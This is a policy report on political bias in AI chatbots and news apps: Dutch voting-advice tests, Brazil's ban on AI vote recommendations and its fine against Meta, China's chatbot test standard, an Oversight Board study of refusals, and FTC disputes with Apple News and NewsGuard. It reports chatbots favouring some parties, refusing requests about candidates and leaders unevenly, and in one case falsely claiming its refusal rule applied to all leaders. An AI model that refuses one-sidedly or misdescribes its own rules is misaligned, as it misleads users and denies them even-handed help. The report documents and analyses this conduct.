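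The liberal D66, the centre-right VVD, the Socialists and the Party for the Animals came first much less often. The farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democratic CDA, the orthodox Protestant SGP and DENK, which campaigns for people with a migrant background, almost never came first. This was true even when a profile matched one of these four parties perfectly, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025). Popularity can't fully explain the pattern, since the CDA was one of the two parties closing in on the PVV, which led the polls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025).

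The regulator's deputy head, Monique Verdier, warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice because "their operation is unclear and difficult to verify". The regulator also called on the companies to stop people from using their chatbots this way, but neither appeal was binding.

### Why the test has a correct answer

Most tests of political slant need someone to decide what counts as neutral. The Dutch regulator avoided this because each profile came from a known party. Suppose a tester writes ten profiles for each of ten parties. A perfect adviser would put each party first ten times, so any two parties would together come first in 20 of the 100 cases. If a chatbot puts the same two parties first 56 times, at least 36 of its answers are wrong. The test also separates slant from ordinary mistakes, which would be spread more evenly across the parties.

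The benchmark is still open to dispute. Someone has to choose the policy statements, and a list with many statements about farming will separate the parties differently from one with many about housing. A voter may care about one issue far more than the rest, or distrust a party whose programme she likes. She may also vote tactically. All the major parties had ruled out governing with the PVV, so a voter who agreed most with that party could sensibly vote for her second choice if she wanted to affect policy.

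These objections matter most for voters with mixed views. They are a weak excuse for the chatbots' treatment of the CDA, because a voter who agrees with the CDA on every question is closest to it whatever weight each question gets. A better criticism of the test is that few people give a chatbot a full list of their positions. Many will just ask whom to vote for, and then there is no correct answer to compare with the chatbot's advice.

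### Brazil's ban on recommendations

Brazil went further and banned the advice itself. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), the court that runs the country's elections, writes the detailed rules for them and judges disputes, unanimously adopted the ban on 2 March 2026, seven months before the presidential election. The ban, in TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), applies to "application providers" that offer AI systems, meaning companies that run online services such as ChatGPT. In translation, it forbids them to "rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, political parties, federations or coalitions", even if the user asks. (A federation is a group of parties that acts as one.)

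A second clause forbids them to issue opinions, indicate an electoral preference or recommend a vote. It also bans "any form of political-electoral favouring or disfavouring", direct or indirect. Two more clauses ban sexual images of candidates and election advertising that amounts to political violence against women. Justice Nunes Marques, who drafted the resolution, said the ban on recommendations would keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote.

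The resolution sets no fine for breaking this ban, but it requires providers to file compliance plans. TSE (2026) set out the details in an ordinance of 27 July. Providers with more than five million monthly users in Brazil had to file by 16 August. Their plans had to describe the safeguards that stop their chatbots from favouring candidates and say how often they would test those safeguards before and during the campaign. A company's own statement is not enough to show compliance, and the court can order a technical audit. If a major change to a chatbot affects the plan, the provider must tell the court within 48 hours. The court could therefore learn of changes that Senator Blackburn's yearly audits would miss.

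The court publishes the name of any provider that fails to file a plan, can demand its data directly, and bars it from registering to carry paid election content. The registration ban would hurt Meta, but not a chatbot company that sells no political advertising. Parties and candidates can also take a provider to court. *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026) reported that eleven platforms filed plans, some of which described ways to avoid recommending a vote.

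The resolution is stricter than the ordinance. Read literally, it makes a single recommendation a breach, even if the chatbot gives only one in ten thousand conversations. Under the ordinance, the targets in a company's plan measure its diligence and do not guarantee results beyond its reasonable control. A company could therefore do everything in its court-approved plan and still breach the resolution.

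### Answers before and after the ban

For *Boca de IA* (2026), the Rio de Janeiro research institute ITS Rio tested seven chatbots in March, before the court published the resolution, and again in May. Researchers opened a new free account on each service and started a new conversation for every question. They asked whom to vote for, who was the best candidate for president or state governor, and who was best on crime, health and the economy. The average share of answers with a ranking rose from 66% to 78% after the ban.

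| Chatbot | Answers with a ranking, March 2026 | Answers with a ranking, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |

The whole increase comes from Meta AI. In March it blocked election questions, but in April Meta moved it to a new model that answered them. Without Meta AI, the average falls slightly, from 77% to 74%. The May percentages are consistent with about 11 answers per chatbot, so ChatGPT's rise from 82% to 91% is a difference of one answer. The figures are good evidence that most of the chatbots were still ranking candidates two months after the ban, but they cannot show whether the ban had any effect.

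ITS Rio's results also depend on a strict reading of the rule. ITS Rio notes that the meaning of the four verbs "rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise" is unclear, and it counted every ranking as a breach, whatever the criterion. In one answer it reproduces, Claude declined to say who was best and then described the leading candidates and their poll numbers, which many people would call information. Grok went further when asked about crime, advising the user to regard Ronaldo Caiado as the candidate with the best proven record of reducing violence in a state. Perplexity, asked who would be the best governor of São Paulo, named the "strongest" candidate and cited betting odds, which indicate who is likely to win, not who would govern best.

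Problems continued into the campaign. In August, the campaign group Eko found that chatbots made mistakes about the election and sometimes suggested candidates, according to Lopes (2026), in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*. Archegas (2026), in *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?*, described the electoral courts' novel interpretations of the AI rules and their difficulties in applying them.

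### The order against Meta

The most prominent case of the campaign was about unequal refusals. President Lula faced Flávio Bolsonaro in a runoff on 25 October. Bot Mutiny's *Brazil Judge Orders Meta Equal Treatment* (2026) reported that Lula's campaign complained that Meta was limiting the reach of its posts and that users could not generate campaign images of Lula with Meta's AI tools. Associated Press' *Brazil's Lula wins electoral court challenge against Meta* (2026) reported that Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze ordered Meta on 15 October to treat the two candidates equally. Meta AI had to apply identical criteria to both, and Meta faced a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) for each day it failed to comply. A majority of the court backed the order the next day.

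Meta's own data, reported in TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), showed that before Meta made corrections, its chatbot had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of those about the other. The summary of the ruling does not specify which candidate had which refusal rate, but the gap is large enough to show that the chatbot treated them unequally.

In November the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais, based on three days at 500,000 reais a day and six at 1 million. It penalised Meta for complying late and only in part with Bellizze's 17 instructions, and for supplying information that was vague, aggregated or in a foreign language. The money goes to a public fund for political parties, not to Lula's party, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Multa de R$ 7,5 mi aplicada à Meta por tratamento desigual* (2026). The court based the case on an older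 duty to protect the integrity of elections, not on the March ban on recommendations.

The court fined Meta without finding, or needing to find, that it had meant to favour anyone. This avoids the problem of intent that weakens the US federal buying rule and the FTC's theory of deception. The judges could set a clear requirement, identical criteria for two named people, and punish Meta for failing to meet it. But they got the refusal rates from Meta, because this fast procedure leaves no room for expert evidence. The fine also came 16 days after the vote, too late to help either candidate.

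### How far a chatbot can move voters

A ban on voting advice makes more sense if chatbots can change votes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which UK adults discussed a political issue, for nine minutes on average, with a model instructed to argue for a particular position. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points further than reading a message it had written, a 41% larger effect. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that a conversation moved opinions by about ten points in total. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, or roughly four points.

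Newer models compare well with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI competed with experts who had strong incentives to win. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) finds sizeable effects on people's behaviour, which does not always change when their opinions do.

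These results support rules against deliberate persuasion better than they support a ban on voting advice. The UK researchers told the model to persuade, and they measured opinions on issues, not votes. A chatbot that lists candidates in order of poll numbers does something much milder. But a person who asks a chatbot whom to vote for may be undecided and unusually willing to follow its answer.

The total effect also depends on how many people ask and whether the answers all favour the same side. Suppose one voter in ten asks a chatbot for advice before a runoff, and one in fifty of those switches candidates because of the answer. Then 0.2% of all voters switch. If they all switch to the same candidate, the margin moves by 0.4 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close race. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out, but the Dutch results show that chatbots from different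 companies can favour the same few parties.

### What a ban on recommendations costs

Brazil's rule is clearest when a chatbot tells someone to vote for a named candidate. Judges would rarely disagree about such an answer, but they might argue at length over whether an essay on taxes leaned left. With a flat ban, the court also doesn't have to decide which advice would have been correct, which it could hardly do for every voter during a short campaign.

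But the ban applies to good advice as well as bad. Dutch voters trust StemWijzer because it ranks parties by how well they match the user's views, and a Brazilian company that offered an accurate AI version would break the rule. So would a chatbot that followed Anthropic's November instructions for Claude, which let it name a candidate who matches the user's priorities. A less restrictive rule could allow matching by any system that passes a test like the Dutch one, for example by ranking the right party in its top three for at least 95% of profiles. The court would then have to approve the profiles and repeat the test after each major update, and the candidates would probably dispute how the profiles described them.

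The ban does not mention plain comparisons of candidates' programmes, but a company that wants to be safe may block those too. Meta AI had the best score in ITS Rio's March test because it blocked all election questions. When the researchers asked who was running for president, it replied that it could not find specific information. That answer ranks no candidates, but it doesn't help a voter who only wants to know who they are. People who know little about politics probably lose the most from such refusals, because they have the most to learn from a simple comparison.

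A chatbot can also obey the ban on recommendations and still favour a candidate, for example by describing one candidate's health plan in detail and opening its account of the other's with a scandal. Brazil's wording on indirect favouring probably covers this, but proving it would require many paired prompts and an agreed way to grade the answers. Meta's refusal rates differed so much that neither was needed to show unequal treatment.

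## China's numerical test for politically acceptable answers

Brazil's judges never had to say how unequal a chatbot's refusal rates may be, but Chinese regulators have set numerical limits in advance. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets pass marks for a chatbot's answers, refusals and training text. The standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

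The standard supports a registration system. Measures that took effect in August 2023 require a security assessment for AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which describes almost any general chatbot. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document called *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It gave the assessment clear criteria, according to the standards-monitoring project SESEC. The 2025 standard builds on that document. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

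The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not compulsory. Its English translators doubt how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete hard and update their models quickly. But a company that wants to register has little reason to ignore the criteria that officials consult.

### The 31 risks

An answer passes if it contains none of 31 risks, which the standard sorts into five groups.

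| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
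| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to mental health | 20 |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, content that doesn't help the user | 20 |

Many of these risks would be familiar to a European or American lawyer. The political ones are mostly in the first group, named after the Communist Party's official list of values. The standard lists harming the national image separately from spreading false information, and it makes no exception for true statements. An accurate account of a famine caused by government policy could therefore fail.

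The risks do not include one-sidedness, and on questions about the Chinese state, "unbiased" in practice means consistent with official positions. A chatbot that defended every government policy and never mentioned a critic could pass, as long as it avoided falsehoods and discrimination. A chatbot might fail if it gave the best arguments for and against one-party rule, because a grader could treat the arguments against it as incitement.

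### Testing a model before registration

Suppose a company wants to register a text chatbot that answers in Chinese and English. Before collecting training text, it samples each source. If more than 5% of a source's content carries any of the first 29 risks, it may not use that source. A source can be a whole web domain, so the rule could exclude an entire foreign newspaper that often criticises the Party. After filtering, staff check at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that sample must be clean.

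The company then writes three banks of questions and updates each at least once a month:

- at least 2,000 questions that test for all 31 risks
- at least 500 that the chatbot should refuse, with 20 or more for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups
- at least 500 that it should answer, with 20 or more on each of 13 subjects, including China's political system, its history, its "heroic martyrs" and gender

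The company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the first bank, and people mark the chatbot's answers. At least 90% must be free of every risk. Software also marks answers to a draw of at least 1,000 questions, using keywords or a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), and at least 90% must again pass. The company also draws at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. With draws of exactly 300, the chatbot must refuse at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer. If it misses any of these thresholds, it fails the assessment of its output.

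A test of a thousand questions is fairly reliable. A model with a true pass rate of 85% would almost never pass at least 900 by luck, but one with a true rate of 89% would do so about one time in six.

The separate refusal limits stop companies from cheating with a chatbot that declines every question, which would do very well on the first bank but fail on the third. A company also couldn't register a chatbot that blocked all questions about politics. If someone asks how China's legislature works, the chatbot normally has to answer, and the answer has to be acceptable.

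However, a chatbot could reach the pass marks while failing every question on one subject. Inciting subversion might account for only 50 of the 2,000 questions, or about 25 in a draw of 1,000. A model that failed all 25 and nothing else would score 97.5%. If it also answered all the subversion questions it should have refused, about 12 in a draw of 300, its refusal rate could still be 96%. Officials seem very unlikely to register such a chatbot, so the pass marks are probably only a minimum requirement.

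### Who decides whether an answer passes

The company is the first to judge the answers. It writes the questions and the criteria for recognising each risk, and employs the people who mark the answers. The standard contains no sample questions or model answers, so two companies could mark the same paragraph about the Cultural Revolution differently. Government departments and outside testing bodies can also use the standard. Because the company needs the authorities to accept its registration, their reading of "harming the national image" matters more than its own.

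This gives the company a reason to mark strictly, because a rejected registration hurts it more than a bland answer does. The cap on refusals limits this caution only for the questions in the third bank, which the company also chose.

A US agency could copy most of the Chinese standard's testing method. The standard sets minimum numbers of questions, requires random draws and includes a check on excessive refusals. These rules would fill some of the gaps in the Energy Department's clause and Blackburn's audits. The agency could fill the question banks with requests from opposing parties, but it would still have to define a failing answer, which the numerical rules don't do. In China, the state defines a failing answer and is also the subject of many of the questions.

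In an official Q&A on the 2023 measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, the Chinese authorities said they issued the measures to carry out instructions from President Xi Jinping and the Party leadership, who had called for both innovation and attention to risk. They also cited false information, misuse of personal data, weak data security, bias and discrimination, and the need to protect national security and the public interest. The measures exempt research and internal tools that a company does not offer to the public.

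A reasonable argument for the test is that a popular chatbot can repeat one false rumour to millions of people, and the company that runs it answers to investors rather than the public. Critics usually reply that citizens also need protection from the state's own falsehoods, and that penalising harm to the national image makes those falsehoods harder to expose.

### Rules for companion chatbots

China now has separate rules for companion chatbots, which sustain a personal or emotional relationship with the user. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released a draft on 27 December 2025 in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025). It and four other government bodies issued the final text on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*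 (2026).

The draft covered any service that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with people. The final text covers only ongoing emotional interaction and excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants and education. A chatbot that explains algebra is therefore outside the rules, but they may apply if its maker adds a character that remembers the user and asks about her day.

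The political duties apply even in these private conversations. Providers may not generate content that harms the nation's honour, violates socialist core values or promotes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that challenge the Party's own. Their training data must also comply with those values. If a user tells her companion chatbot what her grandfather suffered in the Cultural Revolution, the provider has to consider the Party's view of history as well as how to respond to her distress.

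The rules ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors. Other companion services need a guardian's consent if the child is under 14. Providers must take steps to identify minors and put them in a special mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, read summaries of how the child uses the service, block particular characters and restrict spending. Providers may not generate content that could lead minors to imitate unsafe behaviour or develop extreme emotions. The 2025 standard, which covers chatbots in general, also requires services suitable for minors to let guardians limit use and to actively display content that is good for minors. Providers of other services must keep minors out.

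Some protections cover adults too. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must remind users how long they have been chatting. If providers detect a risk of suicide, they must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft would also have banned services that imitate elderly users' relatives, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* Latham & Watkins lists milder duties in the final version, such as guidance on healthy use and prominent warnings.

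These rules set no numerical pass mark for answers. For example, they forbid "excessively catering to users" without saying how much is excessive. Their numerical thresholds are for the size of the service. A provider must assess the service's safety and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), so an order to close the service or its removal from app stores is a greater threat to a large company.

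CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that an official at the regulator acknowledged that human-like AI is useful in education and elderly care but cited concerns about mental well-being. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the draft with laws in New York and California. In Xin's account, US law treats AI as a neutral tool, lets adults choose their relationships with it and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China starts from the user's vulnerability and wants the product itself to carry social values. The user's vulnerability is a good reason to limit emotional manipulation, but it doesn't explain why a companion for lonely people also has to defend the nation's honour.

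### The Oversight Board's study of refusals

China's standard applies to services offered in mainland China, but a model may behave the same way wherever people use it. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) looked for the effects of restrictive speech laws outside the countries that enforce them. The Board reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta funds it through an independent trust but had no role in the study.

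In March 2026, the researchers sent seven requests to ten models from six companies. Two requests asked for criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for content that justified or depicted violence. The targets were four leaders or institutions in each of ten places. Five of these places enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The researchers sent every request five times, in English and from Australia, and collected 13,524 responses. An automated classifier identified refusals and matched human judgments 97% of the time.

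The models refused 14% of the requests for criticism in the freer group and 34% in the restrictive one. Press coverage concentrated on Trump and King Charles, but the freer group is not simply "the West". The gap also varied widely between models:

| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
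| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. It refused four of five against Turkey's President Erdogan, and wrote in one refusal that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". The same model had done well in Anthropic's own test of even-handedness, but that test mostly concerned US politics, and a model that treats Democrats and Republicans alike can evidently still treat governments very differently.

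The results do not mean the models admire these rulers. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, but 57% of those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the freer countries.

DeepSeek's models were unusually favourable to China. V3.2 gave a favourable opinion of Chinese leaders or institutions in all 60 of its answers, and R1 in 84% of 56. The researchers ran both models on outside servers with the host's content filters turned off, so the pattern must come from the models themselves, not a filter on DeepSeek's website. One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek prepared its models for China's registration test, but the study can't prove the connection.

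The Oversight Board suggests, without claiming to know the cause, that models absorb biases from training text, that post-training adds others, and that companies may restrict answers because they worry about governments or legal liability. The first explanation fits the finding by Waight and colleagues that state control of the media influences models. Those researchers saw no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026). Some refusals cited laws against insulting a monarch, but those laws may not have caused them.

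Concern for the user's safety may explain part of the gap. The flyer request described a protest in the country concerned and gave no sign that the user was in Australia. Someone who hands out a flyer against the king in Bangkok can go to prison, so a cautious answer is defensible. The Board warns that protesters in Brisbane might not get help with a flyer about China, but it did not test a request that mentioned Brisbane.

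Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for criticism for Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four free places. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 82.5% and 47.5%. Safety does not explain the higher rates for Taiwan, where criticising the president is legal and ordinary. The models may treat anything close to a dispute with China as sensitive, whichever side the user wants to criticise.

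The study also tested models through the API, not in the companies' own apps, and all six companies now have newer models. When the study came out on 16 July, the Associated Press was still seeking responses from several of the companies, according to ABC News. Their best defence would probably be the danger to protesters, but that would not justify telling users that a rule covers all leaders when it doesn't.

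In *Chilling Political Dissent*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Calvert (2026) contrasts the Board's evidence with the FTC's proposed statement on deception and calls the statement's premise speculative. The FTC's theory would not easily cover these refusals, though, because it concerns distorted answers to factual questions, and a request for a protest flyer is not a factual question. The Board wants companies to publish how they respond to government demands and to tell users when a law or an official request has shaped an answer. A company can do that for restrictions it chose, but it would first have to discover the ones its model picked up in training.

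## US complaints about unequal treatment of news outlets: Apple News and NewsGuard

On 11 February 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, about Apple News, an app that comes with every iPhone. Ferguson had seen reports that the app promoted left-wing outlets and suppressed right-wing ones. He warned that this might violate the FTC Act, the law on which the agency later based its theory of deceptive chatbots. Human editors choose the top stories in Apple News, but chatbots also choose among outlets when they search the web, and the group behind the complaint about Apple makes much the same complaint about them.

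### What the Media Research Center counted

The evidence came from the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative group that monitors the press. Its researchers recorded the top 20 stories on Apple News every morning in January, 620 in all. Left-leaning outlets published 440 of them and right-leaning outlets none, according to *Apple News Is Censoring Conservatives. Republicans Are Fighting Back* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office. The rest came from centrist or unaffiliated outlets.

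MRC took its classifications from AllSides, a company that sorts outlets into five groups from left to right. Using an outside rater was sensible, because MRC could not adjust the categories to suit its case. But each story was classified by its outlet's rating, regardless of its content. NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026), published on MRC's news site, shows that the February count classified Fox News stories about colon cancer and a delayed NASA launch as right-leaning. The figures show which outlets Apple promoted, but not whether the stories were slanted.

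Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources* lists 54 January stories from The Wall Street Journal, which counted as centrist. Tani (2026), in *Apple News’ political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure*, objects that the Journal's opinion pages obviously lean right. Counting its stories as right-leaning would have raised the right-leaning share from zero to about 9%. MRC could reply that the Journal's news reports differ from its opinion pages, and that left-leaning outlets would still have had eight times as many stories as right-leaning ones.

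Tani also notes that the app looks different for each user, who can choose which outlets to follow. AppleInsider's *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2026) goes further and blames MRC's methods for the result. This objection is weaker for stories that Apple's editors select. When MRC's researchers tried to block an outlet, the app displayed a notice that they would still see the outlet's stories if the editors picked them.

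The January count did not compare the stories Apple featured with those it could have chosen. If 1% of the suitable stories each morning came from right-leaning outlets, the probability of picking 620 stories at random without choosing any from those outlets would be about 0.2%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation unless Apple had almost nothing from those outlets to choose from. The editors might have avoided them because of their politics, or because they preferred original reporting and thought other outlets had more of it. To distinguish between these two explanations, MRC would have had to find events that outlets on both sides covered equally well and check whose version Apple featured.

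MRC has since compared Apple with its competitors. *60 to 1* (Moon, 2026) reports that over a year, Apple News featured 4,832 stories from left-leaning outlets and 81 from right-leaning ones, while Google News featured 4,283 and 239. Moon calls Apple "multiple times worse" because its ratio is 60 to 1 and Google's is 18 to 1. But left-leaning outlets had similar shares of all rated stories, 71% on Apple News and 68% on Google News. The ratios differ much more because both apps featured very few right-leaning stories, and a small difference in that number changes the ratio a lot.

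Google News relies mostly on software to rank stories, so the similarity suggests that the politics of Apple's editors aren't the whole explanation. Microsoft's MSN had a different mix, with 226 left-leaning stories in March compared with Apple's 434, according to NewsBusters' *Apple News Was Most Radical of Big Four News Apps in March*.

### Ferguson's legal theory and Apple's reply

According to the FTC, Ferguson said a company that promotes or suppresses articles for their political viewpoint could break the law in three ways. It could violate its own terms of service. It could depart so far from what consumers reasonably expect that not disclosing the practice would be a material omission. Or it could cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

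The argument from the terms of service looks weak. Ars Technica's *Trump FTC wants Apple News to promote more Fox News and Breitbart* (2026) points out that Ferguson cited no specific term that Apple had broken, and Tani reports that Apple's terms promise no particular results. The argument from users' expectations is better, since many people may assume that an app called Apple News gives them a fair selection, but the FTC would still need evidence of this, such as a survey. Injury would be hard to prove because a user who dislikes the selection can open another app or go to a newspaper's website.

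Ferguson denied that the FTC was the "speech police" (Fortune, *Trump's FTC chief says he's not the 'speech police'*, 2026). He accepted that the First Amendment protects technology companies' speech, but said it does not protect "material misrepresentations made to consumers" (Wulfsohn, *Trump FTC sends letter to Apple about alleged political bias*, 2026). David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute called the letter an "end run around the First Amendment". He said the question of bias was irrelevant because the FTC has no authority over which articles Apple selects.

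The Washington Times (2026) printed Apple's response to the MRC report, in which a spokesperson said the app offers more than 3,000 publications, including Fox News, the New York Post and the Washington Examiner, and that users can follow or block any of them. This addresses whether outlets are available, but MRC's complaint was about promotion, and an available outlet may never reach the top stories.

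Two days after the letter, a right-leaning story appeared in MRC's morning sample. By the end of February the sample had included eight such stories, seven from Fox News and one from Britain's Telegraph. In March it included five. MRC's president, David Bozell, called the February change "damage control". According to Tani, Apple had yielded to pressure before, when it added the Daily Mail to its British service after the newspaper complained to UK regulators.

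Senator Blackburn also wrote to Cook, asking how Apple chooses and audits featured articles and how an outlet can appeal against exclusion. Apple's answers could settle more than another count would. Neither her letter nor Ferguson's ordered Apple to do anything. On 2 December Bozell was still urging the FTC to send a second warning and open a formal investigation (Loranger, 2026, *MRC Urges FTC To Open Formal Investigation Into Apple News Bias*).

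MRC's later work relies less on outside ratings. For a report in which it accused news apps of shielding the Democratic politician Abdul El-Sayed from critical stories, MRC rated the tone of the headlines itself, which makes its count less convincing. Google disputes the report, according to Straight Arrow News' *Google disputes report it shielded Abdul El-Sayed from critical news stories*.

### NewsGuard's ratings and the Omnicom order

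NewsGuard, a company founded in 2018 by the journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, rates outlets by reliability, whereas AllSides rates them by their politics. NewsGuard's analysts score each website out of 100 on nine weighted criteria, including whether it repeatedly publishes false information, corrects its errors, uses several sources and differing viewpoints, and discloses who owns and finances it. Publishers can comment before a rating appears, and NewsGuard explains each score. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company has rated 12,765 websites.

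Advertisers use the scores because software places most online ads, and an average campaign runs on 44,000 websites, too many to check by hand. A company that doesn't want its name beside a false cancer cure can exclude sites with low scores. Those sites lose income, so a low score can hurt a publisher even if its readers never see the score.

NewsGuard gave Newsmax, a conservative cable network, a lower score than Fox News and National Review, which compete with Newsmax for advertisers. Since 2022 Newsmax has accused NewsGuard of bias against conservative media, and it lobbied for a congressional investigation. NewsGuard replies that Fox News scores higher than the liberal MSNBC, and the conservative Daily Caller higher than the liberal Daily Kos. These examples make it unlikely that NewsGuard simply scores conservative outlets lower, although NewsGuard chose the examples itself.

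Neutral criteria also leave room for political judgment, because an analyst has to decide which claims to check. Ferguson alleged such bias in December 2024, writing that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. Some on the left object to the ratings too. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low score, sued NewsGuard in 2023, and a federal court dismissed the case because the ratings were protected opinion.

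The FTC addressed the use of such ratings when the advertising group Omnicom wanted to buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion. The agency alleged that advertising firms had coordinated decisions not to advertise on certain sites. In June 2025 it proposed to allow the merger if Omnicom stopped directing advertising based on publishers' political or ideological viewpoints.

The final order, dated 26 September 2025, also covers "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" and views on whether a publisher meets professional standards. NewsGuard says this amounts to a blacklist and that Newsmax urged the FTC to impose it. However, Omnicom may follow a client's "express and individualized direction" (FTC, 2025). A carmaker could therefore tell Omnicom to avoid sites with low NewsGuard scores, but Omnicom could not make that its policy for all clients. The word "blacklist" is somewhat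 too strong, but NewsGuard does lose its easiest route to customers.

The FTC has a reasonable argument from competition law. An advertiser may avoid any website it likes, but if rival agencies agree to avoid the same ones, a publisher can't turn to a competing agency for ads. NewsGuard replies that it has less than 0.1% of the market for tools that keep ads off unsuitable sites. The FTC could also have banned collusion without mentioning journalistic standards.

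### NewsGuard's lawsuit

In May 2025 the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records dating back to its founding, including customer lists and reporters' notes. NewsGuard handed over more than 40,000 pages. It says its legal costs approached 30% of its revenue from advertising-safety services. On 6 February 2026 it sued the FTC, arguing that the demand and the Omnicom condition punished it for its opinions and violated the First Amendment. It also argued that the demand violated the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches.

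The FTC assumed for the sake of argument that some of NewsGuard's work was protected speech, but found that NewsGuard had not shown that the demand would deter an ordinary speaker or that NewsGuard's speech was the reason for it. *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the agency accused NewsGuard in court of misrepresenting Ferguson's remarks. NewsGuard had quoted an April 2025 interview in which he described investigations as "expensive when applied to you even if we don't win". He was talking about regulators' powers more generally, but the remark is awkward for the FTC, which denies using an investigation as punishment.

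In April 2026, three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, agreed to almost the same limits as Omnicom. Eight Republican-led states joined the FTC in the settlement, according to Techdirt's *Oh Look, The MAGA FTC Built The Censorship Industrial Complex* (2026). The FTC then dropped its demand for records because it no longer needed them. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC while the case continued. She found that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not put right, but she left it free to ask again.

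NewsGuard appealed, and its lawyer argued the case on 6 October, as MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) reports. The judges asked him what harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. Friedrich's decision appears to be the latest ruling, and it does not settle whether the FTC violated the First Amendment.

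In August 2025 a judge in the same court had blocked a similar FTC demand for records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, and called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". The FTC appealed. Unlike the demand to NewsGuard, which the FTC had withdrawn, the demand to Media Matters was still in force.

### From news apps to chatbots

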